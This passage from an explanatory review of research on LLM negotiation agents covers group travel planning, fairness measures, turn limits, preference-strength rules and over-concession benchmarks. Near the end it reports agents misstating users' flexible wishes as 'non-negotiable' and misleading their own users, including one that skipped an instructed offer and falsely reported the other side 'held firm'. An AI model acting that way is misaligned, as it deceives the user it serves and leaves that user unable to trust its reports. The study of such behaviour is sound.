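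Simulated legal disputes offer some evidence that people can accept a settlement without liking it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, had language models play the parties and the mediator in civil cases from a Chinese court database. When they instructed every party to put the others' interests first, all parties accepted the settlement in 95% of cases, but their average satisfaction was 47 out of 100. Parties instructed to seek middle ground settled in 99% of cases, with average satisfaction of 67. These figures are for DeepSeek-V3. With GLM-4-Plus, satisfaction differed by only 2 points, so the pattern may depend on the model.

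*MIND* (Do, Yoon and Jung, 2026) describes a travel-planning system in which two to four agents, each representing a traveller, debate one matter at a time. A traveller gets credit for a decision only if it matches what they wanted at the start, so persuading them to accept something else cannot raise the score.

### Measures of a good deal

The choice of measure also matters. In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) re-examined a benchmark with six parties, two of which have a veto. A deal in this benchmark can count as a success even if one of the other four parties falls below its minimum. They therefore also calculated the total utility, the lowest utility and the product of all utilities, partly to check whether models were teaming up against a single party.

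The next table applies several measures to the friends' original wishes.

| Plan | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Total | Lowest | Lowest ÷ highest | Jain's index | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, hotpot, museum | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Train, noodles, museum | 3, −1, 2 | 4 | −1 | −33% | 0.38 | −6 |
| Flight, noodles, museum | 1, 0, 3 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0.53 | 0 |
| Flight, hotpot, beach | −1, 3, −1 | 1 | −1 | −33% | 0.03 | 3 |
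| Train, museum, separate dinners | 3, 1, 2 | 5 | 1 | 33% | 0.86 | 6 |

The total measures how much the group gains but not who loses by it. It ranks the second and third plans equally, although the second leaves Ben worse off than staying at home would.

The benchmark's measure of fairness is the ratio of the lowest score to the highest. This works well enough when every score is positive. If one traveller scores zero, the ratio is zero whatever the others score. If one scores below zero, the ratio rises when the best-off traveller gains more. In the plan with the train, noodles and museum, doubling Ana's score from 3 to 6 would raise the ratio from −33% to −17%, even though the gap between her and Ben would widen. If everyone scores below zero, the ratio can exceed 100%, as with scores of −1 and −4, which give 400%. Travellers in the benchmark average between 5.7 and 10.5 points, so negative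 scores are probably uncommon there, but they can easily occur on a short trip with few wishes.

The benchmark's two main measures are group utility and a fairness ratio. The penalty for splitting the group lowers utility but isn't included in the fairness ratio, so a coordinator can raise the fairness ratio by splitting the group. This seems right when separate dinners leave everyone better off.

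Do and colleagues use Jain's index, which engineers devised to measure how evenly a computer network shares its capacity. For *N* people with utilities U₁ to U_N, it is

(U₁ + U₂ + … + U_N)² / (*N* · (U₁² + U₂² + … + U_N²))

When no utility is negative, the index runs from 1/*N*, if one person gets everything, to 1, if all get the same. The lower limit is 0.5 for a pair and 0.25 for a group of four, so averages over groups of different sizes can mislead. The index also ignores how much there is to share, so it is 1 whether everyone gets one point or five. It is still 1 if everyone loses a point, because it squares everything.

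In the *MIND* experiments, which used GPT-4.1 mini, agents that adjusted their tone to how much their travellers cared raised total satisfaction from 18.03 to 19.96. Jain's index, which measures how evenly satisfaction is distributed, barely changed, from 0.6849 to 0.6838. Neither figure shows how the worst-off traveller did.

The lowest utility shows that and remains meaningful when it is negative. But it often produces ties. Five of the eight plans in which the friends stay together have a lowest utility of 0. Comparing the second-lowest utilities, and then the highest, would break the tie in favour of the flight, noodles and museum.

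A rule that prevents bad deals can raise the lowest payoff without producing many good deals. Ali compared majority voting with unanimity in 18 games played by GPT-4.1, and unanimity raised the lowest payoff by an average of 5.11 points on a 100-point scale. In the 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted, majority voting passed 15 of 24 offers, and all 15 left one group below its fallback. Unanimity passed only two, and both benefited everyone. The worst-off group did better under unanimity mainly because more talks failed.

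The product of utilities rewards both a large total and an even distribution, but only if nobody's utility is below zero. Of the eight plans without a split, the flight with hotpot and the beach has the highest product, even though only Ben would enjoy it, because Ana's −1 and Chloe's −1 multiply to a positive number. The classical theory avoids this by excluding deals that leave someone worse off than no deal. The five plans that remain all tie with a product of 0, while separate dinners have a product of 6.

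The best approach for a group like this is to exclude any plan that leaves someone below their no-deal value, and then report both the total and the lowest utility. Both figures, like the ratio, the index and the product, are meant to show how well people do, so they should come from the original tables. The revised tables are the right standard for judging whether the coordinator understood and kept to what people had agreed. The benchmark's completeness score, for example, should use the revised tables, because a coordinator that still treats the train as essential to Ana has missed something she said.

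The difference between the two scores is also worth reporting. For the hotpot plan it is 4 points, because Ana and Ben each gave up 1 and Chloe gave up 2. Each of them made one compromise, so counting compromises would make their sacrifices look equal.

An original table can also be wrong. If Chloe rejected hotpot because she thought the broth always contained meat, and then learned that the restaurant serves a vegetarian one, she has corrected a mistake without conceding anything. The coordinator should change her original table too.

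### Experiments with limits on turns

*GroupTravelBench* did not vary the cap, and the cap rarely came into play, so the benchmark provides no evidence on whether two is a better limit than one or five. Nobody else appears to have published an experiment comparing different caps on concessions. The closest studies test limits on turns, which restrict concessions only indirectly, since an agent can use a turn to repeat its last offer or to concede everything at once.

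In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiate the salary, holidays and other terms of a job offer, and limited the talks to between five and nine messages.

| Messages allowed | Talks that ended in a deal |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99% |
| 6 | 98% |
| 7 | 99% |
| 8 | 100% |
| 9 | 99% |

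The five talks failed because one agent chose its outside option, not because the messages ran out, so five messages were enough for this model to reach a deal. These figures do not show whether the deals were as good as those reached with nine messages.

The same model did much worse under a time limit. The agents had four, five or six minutes, and each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at an ordinary pace. They reached a deal in only 4% of talks when they were told the limit once, at the start, and in 32% when they also saw the time remaining at every turn. They exchanged about seven messages in both cases, so the lower rate was not due to fewer turns. Their offers were also worth about the same, but agents that could see the time remaining were much more likely to accept one. A plain reminder to act with urgency worked even better than the countdown.

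The effect varied between models. GPT-4.1 went from 45% to 72% with the countdown, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never closed a timed deal. These models are all old now, but the results suggest that a limit affects some agents mainly because they use it to decide when to settle. A cap on concessions cannot have that effect if the coordinator does not know about it, as in the travel benchmark.

Chen and colleagues varied the number of bargaining turns in 100 legal disputes. Longer talks slightly increased the share of settlements and the degree of consensus, but hardly changed satisfaction or the risk of a lawsuit. The parties' instructions mattered far more. With DeepSeek-V3, 8% of cases settled when every party had instructions to compete, compared with 99% when all had instructions to compromise.

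A generous limit on rounds may hardly affect the talks. In Liang and Xu (2026), *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Across nine models, only 24 of the 2,160 talks in the main experiment reached the limit without a deal, and the average was 2.98 rounds. The agents' instructions normally said that delay would reduce their payoffs. When the researchers removed this penalty in a comparable set of talks, the average rose from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, but the deals captured about the same share of the available value.

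Liang and Xu recommend that companies cap the number of rounds to control delay, but they did not test tighter caps. In their study, the strongest models averaged 3.25 rounds and captured 98.9% of the available value, while the weakest averaged 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0%. A cap of two or three rounds would cut short many talks between the strongest models, which seem to use the extra rounds to find better deals.

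The right limit also depends on the number of parties. *A Vehicle-Infrastructure Multi-layer Cooperative Decision-making Framework* (2025) has language models negotiate the order in which vehicles pass, with a limit of 20 rounds of renegotiation. Talks reached the limit when eight vehicles negotiated as a single group, but not when there were fewer vehicles. A limit that a couple planning a weekend would never reach might therefore stop a group of eight from agreeing.

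What happens at the limit can matter as much as the limit. In *TERMS-Bench*, talks that run out of rounds end without a deal, so the friends would stay home. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, agents still talking at turn 31 have instructions to accept any offer better than no deal. If Ana's agent were negotiating with Ben's alone, it would have to accept the trip with the train, hotpot and the beach at that point, worth 1 point to her, even if one more round could have gotten her the museum.

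The agents in *MIND* have three rounds to reach a majority on each matter, after which the traveller who has claimed the strongest wish gets their way. Among the friends, Ana would get her choice of transport, because she is the only one with a must. In the study's groups of four, this fallback decided about 35% of matters when agents did not adjust their tone, and about 12% when they did.

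## Letting the weaker preference yield, and the temptation to overstate

Zeuthen's rule makes the agent with more to lose from a breakdown concede. A simpler rule compares only how much each side cares about the issue in dispute, and the side that cares less gives way. The four tiers allow a rough comparison, since a "must" outranks a "prefer", and a scale from 1 to 10 allows a finer one.

### Why the weaker wish should yield

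Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about how to spend a free afternoon. On a 10-point scale, Ana's wish to see the museum rates 8 and Ben's wish to go to the beach rates 3. If Ben yields, they gain 8 points between them, compared with 3 if Ana yields and 5.5 on average if they toss a coin.

Letting the weaker preference yield raises the users' total satisfaction only if both report the strength of their preferences accurately and a point on Ana's scale means as much as a point on Ben's. Their scales can differ even when both are honest. If Ben rarely rates anything above 4 while Ana rates every museum an 8, Ben will keep giving way to preferences no stronger than his own.

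Another argument for the rule does not depend on comparing people. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree often. In each dispute, winning is worth 2 points to one of them and 1 point to the other, and each cares more half the time. If they toss coins, each wins half of their 2-point disputes and half of their 1-point disputes, averaging 0.75 points per dispute. If the one who cares less yields, each wins all of their 2-point disputes and none of their 1-point disputes, averaging 1 point. Both do better by their own standards, and multiplying all of Ben's points by ten would not change that. But the gain appears only over many disputes, because in any single one, the person who yields would have been better off with a coin toss.

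With three people, following the strongest wish may not give the highest total. On the friends' second trip, Ana's wish for the train is the strongest wish about transport, but Ben's and Chloe's milder wishes together match it. If the group takes the train and also chooses noodles and the museum, Ben ends up with −1 points. So a group that settles each matter in favor of the strongest wish still has to check that the finished plan leaves nobody below their no-deal value.

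### Guessing strength from tone

In March 2026, Do and colleagues built the rule into *MIND*, their travel-planning system. A language model first wrote each traveller's answers to 20 survey questions and gave every preference a strength from 1 to 10. Each agent knows only its own traveller's strengths and may not state them as numbers. The agents settle each matter in several steps:

1. The system picks one agent's proposal at random. That agent argues for it in a tone that matches its traveller's strength: indifferent at 1 to 3, warm at 4 to 6, firm at 7 or 8, and strict at 9 or 10.
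2. Every other agent guesses the proposer's strength from the wording. "Must" or "essential" suggests 9 or 10, and "nice to have" suggests 4 or less.
3. Each agent compares the guess with its own strength. If the proposer seems to care more, the agent yields and votes for the proposal. If they seem to care about equally, it looks for a middle ground. If it cares much more itself, it pushes, which means voting against the proposal and repeating its own wish.
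4. If too few agents agree, the proposer can keep, change or soften its proposal. After three failed rounds, the fallback applies and the strongest wish wins.

The researchers compared *MIND* with agents that debated and voted without guidance on tone or guessing. Both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and the results cover 201 negotiation cases.

| Measure | Comparison agents | *MIND* |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, weighted by strength | 18.03 | 19.96 |
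| Matters settled without the fallback | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| Original wishes that the outcome matched | 25.8% | 23.9% |
| Voluntary agreements that matched the strongest wish | 26.5% | 34.7% |

*MIND* granted fewer wishes than the comparison agents but produced more satisfaction, so the wishes it granted must have been stronger, by roughly 20% on average. A rule that makes the weaker preference yield should have this effect. Proposers whose preference strength was 1 to 3 got their way 21% of the time, compared with 44% among the comparison agents, while those at 9 or 10 got their way 76% of the time, compared with 66%.

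Even so, about two thirds of *MIND*'s voluntary agreements did not match the strongest original wish. Some must have matched nobody's wish, since matching even one traveller in a group of up to four satisfies at least 25% of the group's wishes, and *MIND*'s average was below that. Middle-ground options, which earn nobody any points, probably account for many of these cases.

The comparison also changed several things at once. Besides adding tone and guessing, the researchers told the *MIND* agents to maximise the group's satisfaction and to yield whenever others sounded firmer. They told the comparison agents to represent their own travellers' preferences. The paper says a version with tone but no guessing leads to "stubborn deadlocks", and one with guessing but no tone leads to "silent submission", but it gives no figures for either. It is therefore unclear whether the tone, the guessing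 or the instruction to yield produced the gain.

The agents' 359 guesses were fairly accurate, with an average error of 1.27 points and 90% within 2 points of the true strength. Some of that accuracy may come from the choice of cases, because the researchers selected groups with at least three conflicts between wishes of strength 6 to 8. For those wishes, an agent that always guessed 7 would never be off by more than a point. The correlation of 0.69 between guesses and true strengths is better evidence that the agents were getting some information from the tone. But as in *GroupTravelBench*, the agents shared a convention for expressing strength, because one model wrote and interpreted the messages with similar instructions on how strong wishes sound.

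In two of the published transcripts, the strongest single preference was for the option worth less to the group as a whole. In one, the proposer wanted highly rated restaurants, with a strength of 5, and two others wanted a lower standard, each with a strength of 4. These two overestimated the proposer's strength at 7, so they should have yielded, but they held out until the proposer gave in. The group did better as a result, because the pair's preferences totalled 8 points against the proposer's 5. In the other transcript, two travellers wanted mid-priced restaurants, each with a strength of 7, and a third wanted cheap ones, with a strength of 8. The agents were supposed to aim for 75% agreement, so the two-to-one vote counted as a failure. The fallback would then choose the cheap restaurants, worth 8 points to the group, over the mid-priced ones, worth 14.

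### Estimating what six parties want

A *MIND* agent bases its guess on how one proposer sounds when discussing one issue. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that builds up an estimate of each party's preferences over the course of a whole negotiation.

An agent starts with a list of possible preference profiles for another party and updates their probabilities after each message. Suppose it considers two profiles for Ana equally likely. In the first, transport makes up 60% of what matters to her and dinner 20%. In the second, the shares are reversed. Ana's agent then says that transport is important. The method assumes that the probability of such a statement equals the issue's share, so the statement is three times as likely under the first profile. That profile's probability therefore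 rises from 50% to 75%, and a second statement of the same kind would raise it to 90%. The language model only has to recognise what each message is about and whether it expresses support or opposition, and a formula then updates the probabilities.

The method also learns from offers. It assumes that parties gradually lower their demands, so it favours profiles under which the latest offer is worth about what a party would demand at that stage.

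The researchers tested the method on talks about building a sports facility, with six parties, five issues and 24 rounds. Of 720 possible deals, only three were acceptable to everyone. Another 18 were acceptable to five parties, including the two with a veto. The researchers ran 500 negotiations for each method, using GPT-4.1 for the agents.

| How all the agents estimated preferences | All six accept the final deal | At least five accept, including both veto holders |
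|---|---|---|
| No separate estimate | 37% | 76% |
| Language model guesses the scores directly | 32% | 69% |
| Formula using offers only | 56% | 92% |
| Formula using offers and messages | 62% | 89% |

Most of the improvement came from the formula and the offers. Adding the messages increased the share of deals that suited everyone but slightly reduced the share that suited at least five. When only the leading party made estimates, the messages made almost no difference, with 46% full agreement against 45%.

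With every method, someone proposed an acceptable deal in at least 93% of the talks, but the parties often settled on a different one. Accurate estimates alone did not prevent this. When the language model guessed the scores directly, its average error was almost as low as the full method's and lower than that of the formula using only offers, yet this approach led to the fewest agreements. In other experiments, too, knowing the other side's preferences did not help. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method did better because its accuracy varied less from party to party.

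Their method assumes that the messages are broadly truthful. If Ana's agent claims that transport matters most when she cares more about dinner, the first profile still rises to 75%. Her offers might later show that the claim was false, for example if her agent readily gives up the train but never the dinner. The researchers propose a future version that gives less weight to the messages of a party whose offers contradict them. An agent could still avoid this penalty by exaggerating in its offers as well as its messages.

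### Why agents would exaggerate

The objection to yielding by strength has four premises:

1. The rule gives a disputed matter to whoever claims the stronger wish.
2. Nobody else can verify how strong a wish is.
3. Each agent wants the best result for its own principal.
4. Exaggerating costs nothing.

If all four hold, an agent should claim the maximum strength in every dispute. Suppose Ben's agent calls the beach "essential", though his preference is only a 3. Ana's agent takes this to mean a 9 or 10, compares it with her 8 and yields. Ben gains 3 points, Ana loses 8, and the deal is recorded as a voluntary first-round agreement. Once Ana's agent notices, it will exaggerate too. When everyone claims a 10, the claims carry no information, and an agent that stays honest loses every dispute.

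Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, show how serious the temptation to overstate is in a simple case. Two people face one yes-or-no decision, and each cares either a little (1 point) or a lot (2 points). If they disagree, the one who claims to care more wins, with a coin toss for ties. Someone who cares a little then does better by claiming to care a lot, whatever the other person claims. Among rules that treat both people and both options alike and give nobody a reason to lie, the best is an ordinary vote with a coin toss for ties, which ignores how much each person cares.

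*MIND* avoids the problem by rejecting the third premise. Its agents are told to serve the group and to match their tone to the true strength of their users' preferences. Do and colleagues did not test an agent that broke those instructions. Their approach might work for a travel company that supplies every agent in the group. But if Ben can choose his own agent, he has a reason to pick one that puts him first, and he gains more from it when the other agents yield readily.

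The second premise does not always hold either. Chloe could show a doctor's note for her allergy, and a coordinator might remember that Ben called the beach essential last year and then spent the afternoon in a café. But most holiday preferences can't be checked this way, so the remaining option is to make people give something up when they claim a strong preference.

### One strong claim each

Jackson and Sonnenschein propose settling several issues together and limiting how often each person can claim a strong preference. Suppose Ana and Ben have to agree on transport and on how to spend the afternoon, and getting their way on each is worth these points to them.

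| | Transport | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Train, 2 | Museum, 1 |
| Ben | Flight, 1 | Beach, 2 |

If they toss a coin for each decision, both expect 1.5 points. One time in four, they will fly and visit the museum, which gives them 1 point each, when taking the train and going to the beach would have given them 2 each.

Under the ration, Ana and Ben must each mark one matter as strong and the other as weak. On each matter, a strong mark beats a weak one, and a coin toss settles ties. If both are honest, Ana marks the train as strong and Ben marks the beach, and they get 2 points each.

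Ana cannot gain by marking the museum instead, because she would give up her claim to the train, which is worth more to her. If Ben has marked the beach, both matters go to a coin toss, and her expected result falls from 2 points to 1.5. If Ben has marked the flight, she loses the train and wins the museum, so she gets 1 point instead of the 1.5 she could expect from honestly marking the train.

Under the ration, Ana reports which issues she cares about more instead of how much she cares. She can do this without comparing herself to Ben, so the rule no longer depends on whether her points are worth as much as his.

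The ration still leads to mistakes, because someone who cares equally about both matters has to mark one of them as strong anyway. Jackson and Sonnenschein calculate how often this gives the wrong result when strong and weak wishes are equally common, counting only matters on which two people disagree and one cares more than the other. A coin toss favours the wrong person half the time. The ration's error rate is zero if each person has one strong and one weak wish, one quarter if only one of them does, and one half if neither does. The second case can arise in two ways, since either person could be the one who does, so the average over the four equally likely cases is one quarter, half the error rate of the coin toss.

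The error rate falls further with more decisions. Someone facing 100 decisions will care strongly about roughly 50, so a ration of 50 strong claims forces very few false ones. The version prepared for publication, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), proves that the share of wrong decisions approaches zero as the number of decisions grows, for any number of people and for many kinds of decision. For two-person bargaining, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a finer version in which the loss shrinks exponentially with the number of decisions. The speed matters for travel plans because they involve dozens of choices rather than thousands.

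The proof has been corrected once, on a point that matters to anyone who hopes for complete honesty within the ration.

Jackson and Sonnenschein wrote that rationed agents would lie only as often as the ration forced them to. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, give a counterexample, which can be illustrated with restaurants. A traveller has to name Italian, Japanese and Mexican food once each over three evenings. She wants Italian on the first two and Japanese on the third, so she could get by with one lie by asking for Mexican on the second evening. But if she cannot bear Mexican food when she is in the mood for Italian, she will lie twice, asking for Japanese on the second evening and Mexican on the third. The theorem still holds with a looser limit on the number of lies, and the share of lies still approaches zero.

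### Where rationing breaks down

The theorem requires many similar decisions that don't affect one another. Each person's points must add up across decisions, and whoever sets the ration must know how common strong wishes are. The friends' trip has only three decisions, and Chloe has two strong wishes, the museum and no hotpot, while Ana and Ben have one each. If each friend is allowed only one strong claim, Chloe has to understate one of hers. If she refuses hotpot because of an allergy, that refusal should not count towards the ration.

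The argument for honesty also depends on an agent expecting roughly the same opposition on every matter, but Ben knows that the opposition varies. Suppose each friend may make one strong claim, worth 2 points, and all their other wishes count for 1. The coordinator chooses the option with the higher total on each matter and tosses a coin for ties. If Ben honestly uses his strong claim for hotpot and Chloe uses hers against it, the group eats noodles, visits the museum and tosses a coin between the train and the flight. Ben gets −1 point if they take the train and 0 if they fly, an average of −0.5.

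But Ben was going to lose the dispute over dinner anyway. If he uses his strong claim against the train instead, the flight wins outright, and he gets 0 points for certain. Ana's average falls from 2 points to 1. Better estimates of what the others want, such as those from Konishi and colleagues' method, make it easier for an agent to find such opportunities.

### Saving votes for later

Members of a group that meets regularly can ration their influence over time. *Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) proposes giving each committee member one vote per meeting, to use at once or save for a later one. Casella had bodies such as the European Central Bank's council in mind, but the three friends could use the same system for their annual holiday.

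In Casella's simplest example, two members make two yes-or-no decisions, and neither knows in advance how much the second will matter to them. If the strengths of their preferences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, members do best by using the first vote when their preference is at least 0.5 and saving it otherwise. Ordinary voting then achieves 75% of the largest possible gain over random decisions, and storable votes achieve 84%. Casella proves that two members always benefit from storable votes on average. With more members, storable votes can do worse than ordinary ones, though she expects them to help if the group is large enough, opinions are not too polarised or there are enough meetings.

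People seem to manage this well without solving the mathematics. In the laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006), participants used more votes when they cared more. They didn't follow the theoretically best strategies, but the results were almost as efficient as the theory predicted. Casella and Gelman (2008) proposed using the idea in referendums.

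Rationing strong claims limits how often Ben can insist, while the cap on concessions in *GroupTravelBench* limits how often he can give way. An agent could use both, but the work on rationing concerns people and idealised bargainers, so it provides no evidence on whether language models would use their strong claims sensibly.

### When a user joins the talks

Language-model agents sometimes overstate their users' wishes even when no rule rewards them for it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) compared 11,200 negotiations across seven two-party games and eight models. In half of them, both agents worked from a written description of what their side wanted. In the other half, one agent had a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who gave it instructions, answered its questions and had to approve the final deal.

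Preference hardening, in which an agent presents a flexible wish as a fixed demand, occurred in 2.92% of runs without a user and 17.35% of runs with one. In one run, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". A language model identified these cases, and it agreed well with a human annotator, though this check covered only 20 negotiations.

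Part of the increase may come from the study's design. In some games, the written description contained little that an agent could present as a firm requirement. The seller in one game, for example, learned only that the item cost 40 to produce and that more profit was better. A simulated user could turn this into a target price, which the agent could then present as a minimum.

Agents with a user also bargained harder in other ways. Their opening offers were 0.30 standard deviations more demanding on average. They made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9, and their average concession shrank by 0.37 standard deviations. Making more offers lowers the average concession when the total conceded is the same, because the researchers divided that total by the number of offers after the first. A buyer who goes from $60 to $80 concedes an average of $10 per offer over two further offers, but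 $5 over four.

The side with the user earned 13.7% more on average, with large differences between games.

| Game | Change in payoff for the side with a user |
|---|---|
| Price of a single good | +35.8% |
| Splitting $100 | +25.9% |
| Freelance contract | +19.2% |
| Used bicycle | +12.4% |
| Used car | +1.4% |
| Dividing camping supplies | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

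Pan and colleagues do not report how often the talks failed or what the other side earned. In the first five games, the two sides' payoffs from any deal add up to a fixed amount, such as $100 in the second game, so a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other. Unless the user's presence also led to more agreements, the other side must have lost what the user's side gained. More agreements could explain some of the gain in the freelance contract, where only an hourly rate between $100 and $105 left neither side worse off than no deal.

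In the last two games, both sides can gain by trading, and the user's presence made no significant difference. One transcript shows two campers dividing three packages each of food, water and firewood. Food is worth 4 points a package to the first camper and 3 to the second. Water is worth 3 to the first and 4 to the second, and firewood is worth 5 to both. The first camper's user approved a deal worth 21 points to the first camper and 16 to the second. If the first camper had swapped a package of water for a package of the second's food, each would have gained another point. The user knew only one camper's values, so could not have spotted this.

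Hardening barely correlated with payoffs (0.08), while more demanding opening offers correlated more strongly (0.39). The agents therefore misrepresented their users for little apparent benefit. However, they had no instructions to yield to stronger wishes, so this result does not refute the argument that exaggeration helps when the weaker wish has to yield. *MIND*'s agents do have such instructions, so a false "non-negotiable" would probably work better on them.

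The higher payoffs depended on what the user said. When the user relayed the written description and answered every question with "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared. When the user gave proper instructions at the start and no help afterwards, the gain was 7.0%. In the camping transcript, the user recommends an opening offer and suggests conceding water first, so the agent was getting tactical advice from a second language model. Many real users would give less advice. With three of the models as agents, replacing GPT-5.6 Terra with Claude Sonnet 5 as the simulated user also cut the gain in the $100 game from 24.9% to 10.8%.

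Agents also misled or wrongly pressured their own users in 14.3% of runs, ranging from 1.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% with Claude Haiku 4.5. In one negotiation over how to split $100, a user told the agent to offer $42 and accept the other side's demand for $43 only if the offer failed. The agent said it would, but accepted $43 without making the offer. It then told its user the other side had "held firm".

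## Evidence that language models concede too readily

The agent that accepted $43 without first offering $42 gave up its user's chance of an extra dollar before the other side had refused anything. One such case could be a mistake. Showing that language models do this habitually is harder, because most negotiations require some concessions.

### Telling over-concession from compromise

The hotel booking described earlier illustrates three ways to measure over-concession. The buyer can pay up to €100 a night and the hotel can go down to €80, so both sides can accept any price in that range, which negotiation scholars call the zone of possible agreement. The soft buyer pays €96 and so keeps €4 of the €20 range, or 20%. The steady buyer keeps 60% and the firm buyer about 80%.

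Researchers can also compare an agent with a benchmark strategy. A buyer following the steady rule would have paid the same hotel €88, so the soft buyer overpaid by €8. Or they can check what the agent received in return for conceding. If the hotel had added a breakfast worth €10 when the buyer raised its offer, €96 might have been a good price.

None of these measures is reliable alone. Researchers can calculate an agent's share of the range only if they know both sides' limits, and the result doesn't establish what share would be fair. A benchmark strategy may be a poor one, or may use information that the agent lacked. A concession that brings nothing in return may still be sensible if it keeps the other side from leaving. An agent that accepts every offer would always reach a deal, so the share of talks that end in a deal can't show whether an agent concedes too readily.

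A price negotiation divides a fixed range between buyer and seller, so two copies of the same model that reach a deal can't both get less than half of that range. A claim that a model concedes too much on price therefore has to be about a particular role, such as the seller's, or about how the model does against an opponent other than itself.

### Selling car options too cheaply

*PrefBench* (Lei, May 2026) had three language models sell packages of car options, such as paint, seats and a sound system, to simulated buyers over up to five rounds. The seller was given the package's list price, its own cost (half the list price) and the buyer's rough age and income, but not how much the buyer would pay. Lei ran 7,500 negotiations per model and compared the models with two simple programs. One made random offers. The other opened at about 2.2 times the list price and came down in equal steps,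 but never below 1.1 times the list price.

| Seller | Talks ending in a deal | Average profit per talk | Average profit per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple concession rule | 72.7% | $14,774 | $20,328 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 | $6,816 |
| Random offers | 57.7% | $6,572 | $11,392 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 | $5,988 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 | $4,514 |

The models almost always sold, but two of them earned less than random offers did. They rarely made concessions in the usual sense, because at least 98% of each model's talks ended in the first round. They opened with a price so low that the buyer accepted at once.

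The benchmark's prices make the models' concessions look worse than they are. If every option in Lei's catalogue is equally likely, the average package has a list price of about $13,700, and selling it at that price earns about $6,850. DeepSeek V4 Flash therefore charged roughly the list price on average, and Kimi K2.6 about 17% less. The concession rule's deals averaged around twice the list price. Few real customers would pay double a price they can look up, and the models had no reason to expect buyers who would. Still, with five rounds available, they could have tried a higher price and come down. The results are better evidence that the models did not test the buyer's limit than that they gave in under pressure.

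### Bargaining against a program with known limits

TERMS-Bench, also from May 2026, makes over-concession easier to measure. A program chooses the other side's prices, and a language model only puts its decisions into words, so the researchers know both sides' limits. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in 1,800 negotiations each. They also tested three fixed rules, which moved 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer.

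The next table covers the talks in which a mutually acceptable price existed. A failed talk counts as a share of zero.

| Agent | Share of the range obtained | Talks ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 99.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 69% | 95.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 99.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52% | 99.9% |
| Fixed rule, 30% | 39% | 99.9% |
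| Fixed rule, 10% | 29% | 94.5% |
| Fixed rule, 1% | 27% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 52.2% |

The six models not shown obtained between 60% and 64%. Twelve of the 13 models therefore took more than half of the range and beat every fixed rule, which doesn't suggest that they gave in too easily. But the researchers calculated that they obtained only 57% to 77% of what a near-ideal strategy would have. That strategy relies on full knowledge of how the program behaves, which no agent had.

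The fixed rules are also a weak baseline. The rule that conceded most slowly earned the least, even when it reached a deal, so something other than the speed of its concessions must have reduced its earnings.

Lei's benchmark and the one by Zhang and colleagues both included Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.6. The two models earned less than random offers in Lei's benchmark but beat every fixed rule in the other. Lei turned off their step-by-step reasoning, while Zhang and colleagues set it to the highest level available. The opponents also differed, so the comparison does not show how much the reasoning helped.

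Zhang and colleagues found clearer signs of over-concession when they varied the program's messages. In some versions, the tone revealed whether the program was being conciliatory or aggressive, while in others it was neutral. This information should have helped the agents, but all 13 models obtained a smaller share when they had it, by 1 to 6 percentage points. The researchers conclude that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining brittle. The effect was smaller for all 11 models they retested with real product prices.

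However, the agents did not accept just any price. When no price suited both sides, twelve of the thirteen models never made a deal, and the other made one in only 0.17% of talks.

### Concessions that bring nothing in return

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, from the same month, had a buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Qwen3-235B played both sides. In some talks, the researchers gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities. They scored each deal from 0, where a side would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

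When sellers had the buyer's list, their average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40, even though they should have been able to offer what the buyer wanted most and ask for more in return. The buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, and failed talks rose from 13% to 22%. The scores seem to cover only completed deals. If failed talks count as zero, the buyer gains nothing overall and the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

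The researchers then looked at each offer in which an agent moved towards what it believed the other side wanted, and checked whether the same offer also improved the agent's position on its own top priorities. On average, the agent gained nothing or lost ground. Agents that had the other side's list of priorities got the least in return.

The final contracts suggest that sellers did not get a better price later in return for their concessions either. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within $1,000 of the price in talks where the buyer gave way instead. Looking at one offer at a time could miss a fair trade in which a seller yields on the interior and raises the price two messages later.

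Making both agents state a trade before each offer did not make the deals more efficient. Among agents that had each other's lists, it raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20%. In one published example, each side proposed a sensible trade, but the two trades conflicted.

### Stubborn sellers and extreme offers

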